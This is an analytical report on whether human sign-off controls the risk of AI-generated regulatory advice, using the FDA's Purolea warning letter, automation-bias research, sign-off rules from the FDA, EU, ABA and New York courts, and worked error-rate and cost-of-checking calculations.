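# User sign-off on AI-generated regulatory advice: how confirmation is meant to control risk, and how automation bias weakens it

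## AI regulatory advice and the confirmation step

AI-generated regulatory advice is an AI system's statement of what a law, rule or regulator requires of a particular person or firm, or a compliance document built on such a statement. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a restaurant owner who asks which allergens a menu must list, and a quality manual written for a manufacturer by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The advice can be wrong or incomplete, so a common safeguard is to have a person accept it before anyone acts on it, and to record the acceptance. This recorded acceptance is called sign-off, or confirmation.

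How much good the confirmation step does depends on who signs and what that person does before signing. Research on aircraft and industrial plants, much of it decades older than today's AI systems, has found that people who oversee a machine that is usually right tend to go along with it when it is wrong, which gives some reason to doubt that sign-off will catch errors. Few experiments deal with regulatory advice itself, but there is one well-documented enforcement case.

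### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to the owner of a small firm in Livonia, Michigan. A warning letter sets out what the agency regards as significant violations and gives the firm fifteen working days to answer. The agency may then seek seizure of goods or a court injunction. Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators spent three days there in October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. Most of the letter is unrelated to Purolea's use of AI.

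The firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced its product specifications (the limits a drug must meet), its procedures, and its master production or control records (the templates for making and checking each batch). The FDA objected that the firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules of good manufacturing practice, and treated that failure as a separate violation.

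The FDA also described an example of what it called overreliance. Purolea had distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm said it had not known that validation was legally required because the AI agent, in the FDA's paraphrase, "never told you it was required".

Process validation is the evidence that a process will keep turning out good product, whereas a test of a finished sample shows only that the sample was good. The FDA's compliance guide *CPG Sec. 490.100 Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products* describes a validated process as one with "a high level of scientific assurance that it will reliably produce acceptable product". A manufacturer normally validates a process by studying it during development, qualifying the equipment, and making a set of full-scale batches under ordinary conditions to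 see whether they come out right. The FDA generally expects all this before the first commercial sale. The guide covers drugs that need approval before marketing, and Purolea had no approvals, but according to the guide the duty to validate comes from the manufacturing regulations for finished drugs in general.

A newcomer could easily miss that duty even while reading the regulation. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers written procedures for production and process control and does not contain the word "validation" (FindLaw, *§ 21.211.100 Written procedures; deviations*). To recognize the duty, a reader has to know how the agency interprets the section or have found the guidance that explains it.

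The FDA's letter to Purolea was its fourth warning letter to mention AI, according to *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (Adrien, 2026). The agency did not forbid AI drafting. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, says the FDA objected because no one had reviewed the AI-drafted documents, not because the firm had used AI to draft them. She adds that the documents were "completely inaccurate" and that nobody at the firm knew enough to see it. Her account goes further than the published letter, which lists no specific errors in the documents but does establish that the firm skipped the review and missed at least one major requirement.

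### Who is supposed to say yes

Purolea had already stopped making drugs when the FDA sent the letter. The FDA wrote that if the firm starts again and uses AI for compliance work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

The quality unit is the part of a drug company with the power to say no. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. Paragraph (c), the one the FDA invoked against Purolea, extends this to every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under section 211.100 the unit must also review and approve the written production procedures after other departments have drafted and approved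 them, and under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* it must do the same for production records. None of these provisions mentions AI, and none needs to. The duty attaches to the document, whoever or whatever wrote it, so the FDA could apply an old sign-off rule to a new kind of drafter without writing anything new. (Other fields have sign-off rules of their own, which differ a good deal in what they ask of the signer.)

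The FDA's guidance *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) describes how companies usually organise the quality unit. Quality control staff test materials and decide whether each batch may leave the plant; quality assurance staff review procedures and records and carry out audits. The agency normally expects the unit to be independent of production, and recommends choosing staff for their scientific and technical understanding, their knowledge of the product and process, or their skill in assessing risk. The unit's signature is supposed to add competence that the person who wanted the document may lack, and a judgement less influenced by the wish to proceed.

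Confirmation can come from the person who asked for the advice (user sign-off) or from someone qualified to judge it (professional sign-off). If Purolea's owner had read and initialled the AI's procedures without training in drug manufacture, that would have been user sign-off. The FDA's condition points to professional sign-off because it names the quality unit, not simply "a human".

In a very small firm, the two can be the same. The eCFR defines a quality control unit as "any person or organizational element" to which the firm assigns the duties, so one person is enough. The FDA accepts that a single individual may handle both production and quality in very limited circumstances. It recommends, but does not require, that another qualified person who has no part in production review the quality work from time to time. A sole owner who asks an AI agent for a procedure, appoints herself as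 the quality unit and signs the result might meet the wording of the FDA's condition while providing little more than user sign-off. The agency seems to have recognized that Purolea needed more, since it advised the firm to engage a qualified consultant, who should also audit the whole operation before the firm tries to settle its compliance status.

An automated system has a "human in the loop" if its output takes effect only after a person has acted on it, which is a weaker safeguard than the phrase suggests. Purolea arguably met this definition all along, because people had to adopt the documents its AI agents wrote and follow them when making drugs. But the firm had no step at which someone with the right knowledge examined the documents and could refuse them.

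### From question to record

Sign-off is the third of five steps. Someone asks an AI system a question, the system returns advice, a reviewer (who may be the user or a professional) confirms the advice, someone acts on it, and the firm keeps a record. An error can enter at any step, but the reviewer checks only what the first two have produced.

The least-known part of the Purolea case is what the firm asked its AI agent. The FDA did not publish the firm's prompts, and it redacted the name of the AI product. The prompts matter because a request to write a batch record differs from a request to list everything a firm must do before it sells a drug. An AI agent could carry out the first request competently and leave out process validation because nobody had asked about it. It could also fail at the second. The firm's reply that the agent never told it about the requirement fits both possibilities.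 The firm was also under inspection, with an obvious interest in blaming its tools, and its reply is public only through the FDA's paraphrase.

The advice consisted of specifications, procedures and master records. Nobody carried out the review that the FDA required. The firm acted on the advice anyway and made and distributed drugs, some of which were still within their shelf life and on the market when the letter went out.

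The trade publication BioPharm International (2026) used the case to list what controlled AI drafting needs, including controlled source material, qualified review, approval by the quality unit, a version history, and retained evidence that someone checked the final document before use. That evidence matters to an inspector who arrives months later and has to determine whether anyone examined the document before filing it.

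The same letter also faulted Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, in which suppliers report their own test results, without adequately testing the ingredients itself or establishing at suitable intervals that the suppliers' analyses were reliable. Drug regulation therefore already expects firms to check both what they receive from outside and how reliable its source is. For AI, the FDA required review of each output but did not require the firm to measure how often the AI agent gets things wrong, so catching errors depends almost entirely on the reviewer. Richardson made a similar point to Eglovitch, saying that the agency had concentrated on the outputs and had not addressed the inputs.

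### The trouble with checking a machine

Doubts about whether people can reliably check automated systems are older than AI-generated regulatory advice. In the decades after the Second World War, computers took over routine control of chemical works and power stations, leaving operators to watch for faults. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them and can only judge in a general way whether they look acceptable.

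A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write instrument readings in a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same concern applies to sign-off. She based her argument on earlier studies rather than an experiment, and it concerns industrial plants that change from minute to minute. Someone reviewing a compliance document can take an afternoon over it, so time pressure is mostly not a problem. But reviewers still have to judge work they gave to a machine because they could not do it, or could not do it as well.

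Automation bias, a term from 1990s aviation research, is the tendency to favour an automated output and neglect evidence against it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied it with Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, as cockpit computers were taking over navigation and fault diagnosis. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style scenarios to pilots of aircraft with electronic displays. They describe the bias as people relying on automated signals instead of checking for themselves, using the signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

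In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that can result from automation bias. A commission error is following wrong automated advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A supplement maker would commit this error by printing a label that promises to cure shingles because an AI system said it was allowed, when the regulator's contrary guidance was easy to find online. An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not raise it. The researchers were concerned with pilots, but others have since applied the idea to AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, says the bias has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

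Purolea's failure over process validation was an omission error, at least if one takes the firm at its word. The firm did not describe an agent that had declared validation unnecessary. The subject, on its account, never came up, and the firm took the absence of a warning to mean that there was nothing to do. (If the AI-written procedures were also wrong, as Richardson believed, then adopting them was a commission error as well.)

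The aviation research does not match the Purolea case exactly. In Skitka's laboratory task, the automated aid sometimes failed to announce an event, but participants could see it by checking a gauge or map on the same screen, and they had learned that those instruments were always accurate. Purolea's closest equivalent was the regulations and agency guidance, which were public but scattered, and useful only to someone who already suspected that a requirement might be missing. Inattention may explain part of what went wrong at Purolea, but so may ignorance of drug manufacturing, which the rest of the inspection suggests the firm had before it consulted any AI.

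The FDA requires that, in future, a person from the quality unit review and clear what the AI agent produces. But according to the firm, the agent's output did not include the requirement that Purolea missed, so reading and signing every AI-written page before production began might not have caught the omission.

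## Who must confirm, and what the rules ask of them

The FDA's condition for Purolea applied to one firm, but later in 2026 Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, stated it as a rule for drug makers in general. According to Health Law Advisor, a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Davis accepted that AI can help with manufacturing documents but said that "an expert human representative of the firm's quality unit" must review, clear and authorise any output of an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The letter to Purolea had asked for an authorised representative, without the word "expert". The added word matters most in very small firms, where an owner can appoint herself as the quality unit, but Davis did not say in those remarks who counts as an expert.

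In July 2025, European drug regulators proposed stricter rules in a draft of Annex 22, an addition on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, explains that under the draft, firms should not use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, in critical manufacturing applications. They may use it for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for confirming that the output suits its purpose.

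American lawyers have two texts to consider. The American Bar Association (ABA), which drafts model rules of professional conduct, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in 2024. New York's court system adopted Part 161 in March 2026, with a model rule on AI in court filings that individual judges may adopt. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines both, along with New York's other official documents on legal AI. AI companies also set conditions through their terms of use. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives that requirement as it stood after the July 2026 amendments.

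| Rule | When it applies | Who confirms | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA position on drug manufacturing | A firm uses AI output for manufacturing compliance | An expert from the quality unit | Review, clear and authorise the output before use |
| EU draft Annex 22 | A firm uses generative AI for non-critical manufacturing work | Qualified staff | Confirm that the output suits its purpose |
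| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | A lawyer uses generative AI | The lawyer | Verify as much as the tool and the task call for |
| New York's Part 161 model rule | Someone files an AI-assisted document with a judge who has adopted the rule | Whoever signs, lawyer or not | Review carefully and make sure nothing is invented |
| Anthropic's terms of use | A business gives consumers legal or financial output from Anthropic's models | A human, and in an older version a qualified professional | Review the output before it reaches the consumer (older version) |
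| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation uses a high-risk AI system | People whom that organisation assigns | Monitor the system and override it where necessary |

### When the duty applies

The FDA's duty applies to the document, so no one needs to classify the AI or assess its risk first. The other rules depend on who is using the AI or for what purpose, and much ordinary regulatory advice falls outside them.

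A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot which allergens her menu must list is not a lawyer and files nothing in court, so neither Opinion 512 nor Part 161 applies to her. If she asks her lawyer, and the lawyer asks the same chatbot, Opinion 512 applies to the lawyer's use of the same answer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets different requirements for consumer and business uses. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) lists legal and financial uses among those that need additional safeguards, such as a human in the loop and a disclosure that AI is involved. The update clarifies that, from 15 September 2025, these requirements apply to output that reaches consumers and not to dealings between businesses. This fits Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which describes the high-risk requirements as applying to uses with an elevated risk of harm "to individuals". A company that runs a tenants' rights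 chatbot on Claude would therefore need a human in the loop, while a company that sells a compliance assistant to drug manufacturers apparently would not. Anthropic linked the clarification to the growth of business use. It is reasonable to assume that businesses have their own experts, although Purolea did not.

How the draft Annex 22 applies depends on the word "critical", which Drapeau takes to mean manufacturing decisions that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Specifications and master production records directly affect product quality, so on a plain reading the draft would have barred a language model from writing the documents that Purolea's agents wrote, however carefully someone checked them afterwards. A manufacturer could argue that approving a specification is the critical step and that drafting one is clerical work. The draft does little to settle this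 for AI agents because, as Drapeau points out, it never uses the word "agent".

The exclusion may not survive. Industry objected to it during a consultation that closed in October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consult experts on possible controls. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a notice written before the workshop, reported that the agency was reassessing its position on generative AI and wanted advice on topics including technical guardrails and human oversight. Drapeau found no final annex in the EU guide as of 11 August 2026. The inspectors' working group was then aiming to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. Drapeau expects some softening but thinks it will change little for the reviewer, because a qualified person will have to answer for the decision either way.

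The EU's AI Act mostly has no general rule on confirming AI-generated regulatory advice. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An amending regulation postponed the first date from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, that regulation entered into force six days before the old deadline.

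Even after those dates, a tool that tells a firm what its own duties are will normally not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive. The list covers particular uses in eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and it includes a system only if the provider intends it for one of those uses. Advising a company on its own compliance is not one of them. Such a tool is also unlikely to qualify under the product-safety route, which covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one.

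The closest entry in Annex III covers systems that help judges and other judicial authorities research and apply the law. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this entry excludes systems used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The European Commission also excludes chatbots on court websites that tell visitors which documents they need and when their deadlines are, although this is advice about what rules require. Several other entries concern the evaluation of natural persons (human beings), so they do not cover a system that assesses only companies.

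The answer can change if a tool does more than advise. Software that explains employment law to a manager is probably outside Annex III, but it falls within the annex if it also ranks job applicants. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, warns that a broadly marketed general-purpose assistant may be presumed high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes the listed uses. A firm that asks such an assistant about its own duties might then be using a high-risk system, only because someone else could use it to screen job applicants. All of this rests on draft guidelines, which will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

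The draft guidelines are clearer about human review, which has almost no effect on how a system is classified. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve its output, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Who may sign, and what record remains

Most of these rules call for professional sign-off in some form. An older version of Anthropic's terms was unusually specific in requiring businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional in the field review the content before consumers saw it. Consumers therefore had nothing to confirm. This can work for a letter or a report, but it is hard to see how a chatbot that replies within seconds could comply.

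Under New York's model rule, by contrast, the signer may be the user. People who represent themselves in court have the same duties of review as lawyers, and a judge may sanction them if they fall short. Williams objects that this places the duty on those least able to fulfill it, and found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Much like a small firm without a compliance department, they must meet a professional's standard with a layperson's knowledge. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to draw on the expertise of others to understand a tool, but Williams doubts that such experts can help much yet, given how little anyone has measured.

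The AI Act leaves the choice of reviewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For remote identification of people by face or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two-person rule is the most concrete instruction in the article, but it does not specify how thoroughly each person must check the match.

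In drug manufacturing, the record of the review is normally the quality unit's approval of the document. In a New York court, it is the signature on the filing, which certifies that the review took place. Neither record has to show what the reviewer compared the text with or how long the review took. Williams notes, however, that New York's court system keeps the prompts of its own judges and staff as institutional records, open to audit. Under a similar rule, Purolea would have had to keep its prompts.

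### How much checking is enough

After quoting Davis, Health Law Advisor asks how much review the FDA requires. One possibility is a sliding scale, under which a firm may check its AI tool's output less once it has shown the tool to be reliable. The blog suggests this could encourage better tools. Without such a standard, quality staff have little reason to check less, since the agency might hold them responsible for any errors they miss. In February 2026 the FDA's drug centre published a list of planned guidance, some of which might help, but for now firms have only the instruction to review everything.

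Under Opinion 512, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less where earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The model rule in Part 161 has no such allowance. It requires the user to "carefully review" an AI-assisted filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

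A lawyer can let past experience decide how closely to read an AI summary meant for her own use and still look up every authority in a brief for the court. Looking up authorities is finished once she has found each case and statute, while careful review has no such stopping point. The duty to catch fabrications covers only what is on the page, so a filing that cites only real cases but omits the one that controls the outcome would satisfy that part of the rule.

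Williams mainly objects that lawyers lack the evidence to use the sliding scale. To know when to check less, they would need to know how often a given tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies mostly measure how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at one point in time. One study found wrong or unsupported answers in 17 to 33 per cent of queries to commercial legal research tools, but Opinion 512 cited that study in 2024, so the figures are for products at least two years old. They are a poor guide to today's error rates, which could be higher or lower.

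A lawyer's own testing may not fill the gap. If she tries a tool on thirty research questions and finds no mistakes, she can be fairly sure it errs on fewer than one question in ten, because a tool with that error rate would pass only about 4 per cent of the time. But a tool that errs on one question in fifty would pass the same test more than half the time. If her firm asks that tool several hundred questions a year, it will still get several wrong, and she can't tell from the test which ones.

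The result may not carry over to the next task either. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents, and then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. She might also use a tool adapted to one state's law for filings in another. Either way, her experience is real but comes from a different task. A compliance officer would face the same problem after testing an AI system on labelling rules and then asking it about process validation. Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so even a good test goes out of date.

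A written policy does not ensure that staff verify AI output. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material despite the firm's written rule that staff must independently verify AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification that tool and that task needed. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since checking whether a cited case exists needs no statistics about the tool. The argument is stronger for errors that are hard to find, such as a misread holding or a missing requirement.

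Some rules keep AI out of certain tasks, so no one has to confirm its output. New York's interim policy for judges and court employees declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, and the EU's draft Annex 22 does something similar for critical manufacturing work. These rules imply that no amount of review is enough for such tasks. The drawback is that people can't use the tools even when the output would have been right.

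### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets reviewers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output when they see fit. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much good in its present form.

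Their first objection is that Article 14 places the awareness duty on providers alone, although deployers also control causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many outputs each reviewer must get through, what training reviewers get, and whether anyone holds them to account. An AI company could put a warning on every page of a compliance document, but it could not stop a customer from giving one manager two hundred such documents to review in an afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier think one can plausibly read Article 26, on the choice of reviewers, as extending the duty to deployers for the causes they control. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and no court has yet decided the question.

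They also worry that providers will treat the duty as merely one of giving notice. A sentence in the manual telling reviewers that people tend to trust machines too much would arguably satisfy the wording. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that leaves reviewers as trusting as before should not count. This is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, although it goes beyond the wording. It could also lead a cautious provider to design a system that makes reviewers suspicious of everything, and the deployer would bear the loss when its staff reject correct outputs.

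Enforcing awareness of automation bias is harder, because awareness is a state of mind. A single approval of a wrong output proves little, since an attentive reviewer might have made the same mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias with experiments and many observations, but few regulators would have the resources to restage a company's review process. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that cases would depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. The logs and technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems are therefore more useful than a signature alone.

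An expert would also need to know what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software treats its results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent, and so fails the provider's own test. A reviewer who accepts the list may still have judged it fair on other grounds, and EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold. Regulatory advice is sometimes easier to check. An expert can find out whether a drug maker had to validate its process before selling, and an approval that contradicts the answer is wrong. Other regulatory questions call for judgement, which again makes it hard to establish the right decision.

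Laux and Ruschemeier place some hope in harmonised standards, technical norms that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. They want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that "awareness" has a more specific meaning. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Meanwhile, companies have begun to work out their own ways to apply the Act. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the Act's operational guidance as limited. They worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements, including Article 14, into a list of questions for developers.

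New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation has given plainer advice, though to regulators about their own use of AI, not to the firms they regulate. It warns that automation bias can undermine human review "even when it is formally in place", and tells agencies to design reviews that require people to question an output before confirming it. Reviewers should understand the system well enough to question it, and be able to defend the decision without relying on the AI's suggestion. The agency must document the AI's part in any decision, since members of the public have a legal right to ask how a decision about them was made. The ministry also wants agencies to check periodically how reviewers engage with the AI, as well as how the AI performs. Such checks could reveal that staff approve everything, but the ministry does not suggest what share of wrong outputs they should catch.

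## How much risk a confirmation can remove

None of the sign-off rules from the FDA, the American Bar Association or the EU sets a minimum detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. Yet the detection rate largely determines what a confirmation is worth. If a firm gets N answers from an AI system, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones, the number of wrong answers that pass is

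N × e × (1 − d)

If a firm asks an AI system 1,000 questions a month and the system gets 4 per cent of them wrong, the firm receives 40 wrong answers. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of these let 28 through, while reviewers who catch 90 per cent let 4 through. If the AI improves until only 0.5 per cent of its answers are wrong, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch just 10 per cent, an average of 4.5 of the 5 wrong answers still get through each month.

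| AI error rate | Detection rate | Wrong answers | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 4% | 90% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The firm in the last row is about as safe as the one above it, but its reviewers stop one error every two months. The fall to 10 per cent is illustrative. All three firms would have close to a thousand signatures a month on file, so an inspector could not tell them apart from the signatures alone. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes the same point about safety-critical design work, where a recorded acceptance guarantees that an authorised person released the output but does not show how likely the output is to be correct.

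Reviewers also reject correct answers. If they override 2 per cent of them, the firm with the weaker AI loses 19 good answers a month, which may be acceptable if reviewers also catch 36 bad ones. With the better AI, the same override rate loses 40 good answers for every error caught. Some of these overrides only cause delay, but others replace a right answer with a wrong one, adding an error that the formula leaves out.

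A single detection rate can also mislead because errors differ in cost and in how easy they are to see. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrong answers cite a rule that does not exist, at a cost of $500 each, and reviewers catch 27 of them. The other 10 omit a requirement, at a cost of $20,000 each, and reviewers catch one. Reviewers would then catch 70 per cent of the errors but prevent only 16 per cent of the loss.

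### How often the AI is wrong

AI-generated regulatory advice has no general error rate that can be put into the formula. Researchers have tested particular models on particular kinds of question, and the results differ widely.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a compliance officer's work. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Three people with legal training and ten AI models then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with a given article of the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, came within one point of the median human score on all but 7 excerpts (6 per cent).

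Six per cent is a low estimate of e. A one-point difference is enough to move an excerpt from the middle of the scale to the compliant side. The models were also given the text of the article they had to apply, so the test did not measure whether they could find the right rule themselves. Purolea's AI agent failed at that step, according to the firm. But the people disagreed too. They gave one excerpt about credit scoring a 1, a 5 and a 5, and in a case like that it is not obvious what a wrong answer would be.

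Some of the models tended to score leniently. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a higher compliance score than the median expert on 54 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one on under 2 per cent. A firm that hopes to be told it complies has little reason to question a lenient score. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less closely overall.

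Error rates can be much higher where the law has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models did well on established contract principles and older cases in Indian law, but that the rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 per cent on recent statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 317 wrong ones, and reviewers who catch 30 per cent of them would miss 222. The average rate would be lower, but a new rule is one of the most common reasons for a firm to ask a question.

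The facts that users supply also matter. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) inserted contradictions into the facts of tax problems. When asked to solve a problem, the models calculated an answer despite the contradiction and presented it confidently, but when asked to check the same facts, they reported the conflict. Tests with clean facts will therefore understate e for clients who muddle their own figures, though a firm can catch some of these errors with little effort by having the AI check the input before anyone reviews the output.

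Official chatbots have done badly in public tests. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Canada's auditor general reported in October 2025 that the tax agency's chatbot had answered two of six test questions correctly. Neither result gives a usable error rate, because journalists look for failures and two correct answers out of six are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. These chatbots answer the public directly, so the only person in a position to confirm the advice is the business owner or taxpayer who needed it.

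A firm that wants its own figure for the error rate needs a large sample, and someone who knows the right answers has to mark every case. Tan calculates that it takes 299 independent cases with no errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at most 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1 per cent. The same calculation gives about 600 for the 0.5 per cent in the example above.

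Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how well the firm did without AI. If its staff would have got 50 of the same 1,000 questions wrong on their own, then 28 errors is an improvement, even with mediocre reviewers. Tan works out when a process that screens AI output beats the one it replaces, and argues that the two must be compared on the cases the screen lets through, since these may be the easy ones. This comparison does not extend to human reviewers, because a sign-off procedure puts no limit on their error rate and they have already seen the AI's answer when they decide.

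### When a check pays

Checking takes time that someone has to pay for. If L is the loss from one wrong answer that passes and c is the cost of checking one answer, a check pays when

e × d × L > c

The product e × d is the chance that a given check stops an error. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents an AI agent system for legal work, puts the cost of a lawyer's time at $349 an hour, a figure from the legal software company Clio. At that rate, a ten-minute check costs about $58. If 4 per cent of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, the check pays when an error would cost more than about $4,800. If reviewers catch 90 per cent, the threshold falls to $1,600. With the improved AI and the inattentive reviewers, it rises to $116,000.

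The cost of checking should include wrong overrides, where a reviewer rejects a correct answer. If reviewers reject 2 per cent of correct answers and each of these rejections wastes $200, the average cost of a check rises by about $4. The increase is much larger if a rejection means cancelling a product launch rather than looking something up again.

These thresholds are low for a regulated business. A drug maker that sells products made by an unvalidated process can lose far more than $116,000, so even a poor check may be worth ten minutes. But if the reviewer cannot detect the error at all (d = 0), for instance because the advice omits a requirement she has never heard of, the check is not worth doing, however large the loss.

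A quick check may catch only the errors that are easy to find. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines AI tools that check whether a cited case supports the proposition it is cited for. It warns that a reviewer who only confirms that the case exists, or takes the model's explanation at face value, may miss the errors found in its tests. Even people with a strong motive to look can miss obvious errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the opposing lawyers apparently learned of fabricated citations in the other side's papers only after the court raised the matter.

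The rule also depends on whose losses are counted. Much of the harm from a badly made drug falls on patients, so a firm that counts only its own losses will check too little. Penalties can close part of the gap. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. That is too optimistic as a description of the whole profession. Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there have been, so the count does not give a failure rate, but many people have evidently skipped the check or done it badly.

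### The verification-value paradox

There is little point in using AI if checking its output takes as much effort as the AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because they owe the court a duty of honesty and AI output isn't tied to what is true, so any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and reasons that the more we trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients, and so the more important checking becomes.

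In terms of the break-even rule, Yuvaraj expects L, the loss from each error, to rise as lawyers hand over more of their work, but better tools also lower e, the error rate. If the error rate falls from 4 to 0.5 per cent and the detection rate stays the same, L has to grow eightfold before a check is worth as much as it was. Better tools don't in themselves imply such a rise, but it could happen if, for instance, a firm moves from using AI for internal notes to using it for filings with a regulator.

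Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's rebuttal in an online legal magazine, denies that there is a paradox. It argues that lawyers have always verified work such as junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion studies to show that AI output takes longer to verify. A lawyer with more than thirty years' practice replied in the comments that nobody needs a study to see the difference, because people can spend a long time searching for a case that does not exist, and textbooks and citators don't cause such searches.

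Neither side gives timings, and the available figures leave out the time a lawyer must still spend reviewing the AI's draft, which is the part in dispute. *Parthenon Law* puts the AI's cost at $0.81 per legal matter, against an estimated $4,399 for a lawyer. At $349 an hour, $4,399 buys between twelve and thirteen hours. If the review takes four hours, the firm saves more than eight, but it saves nothing if the reviewer has to redo the research to tell whether the draft is complete.

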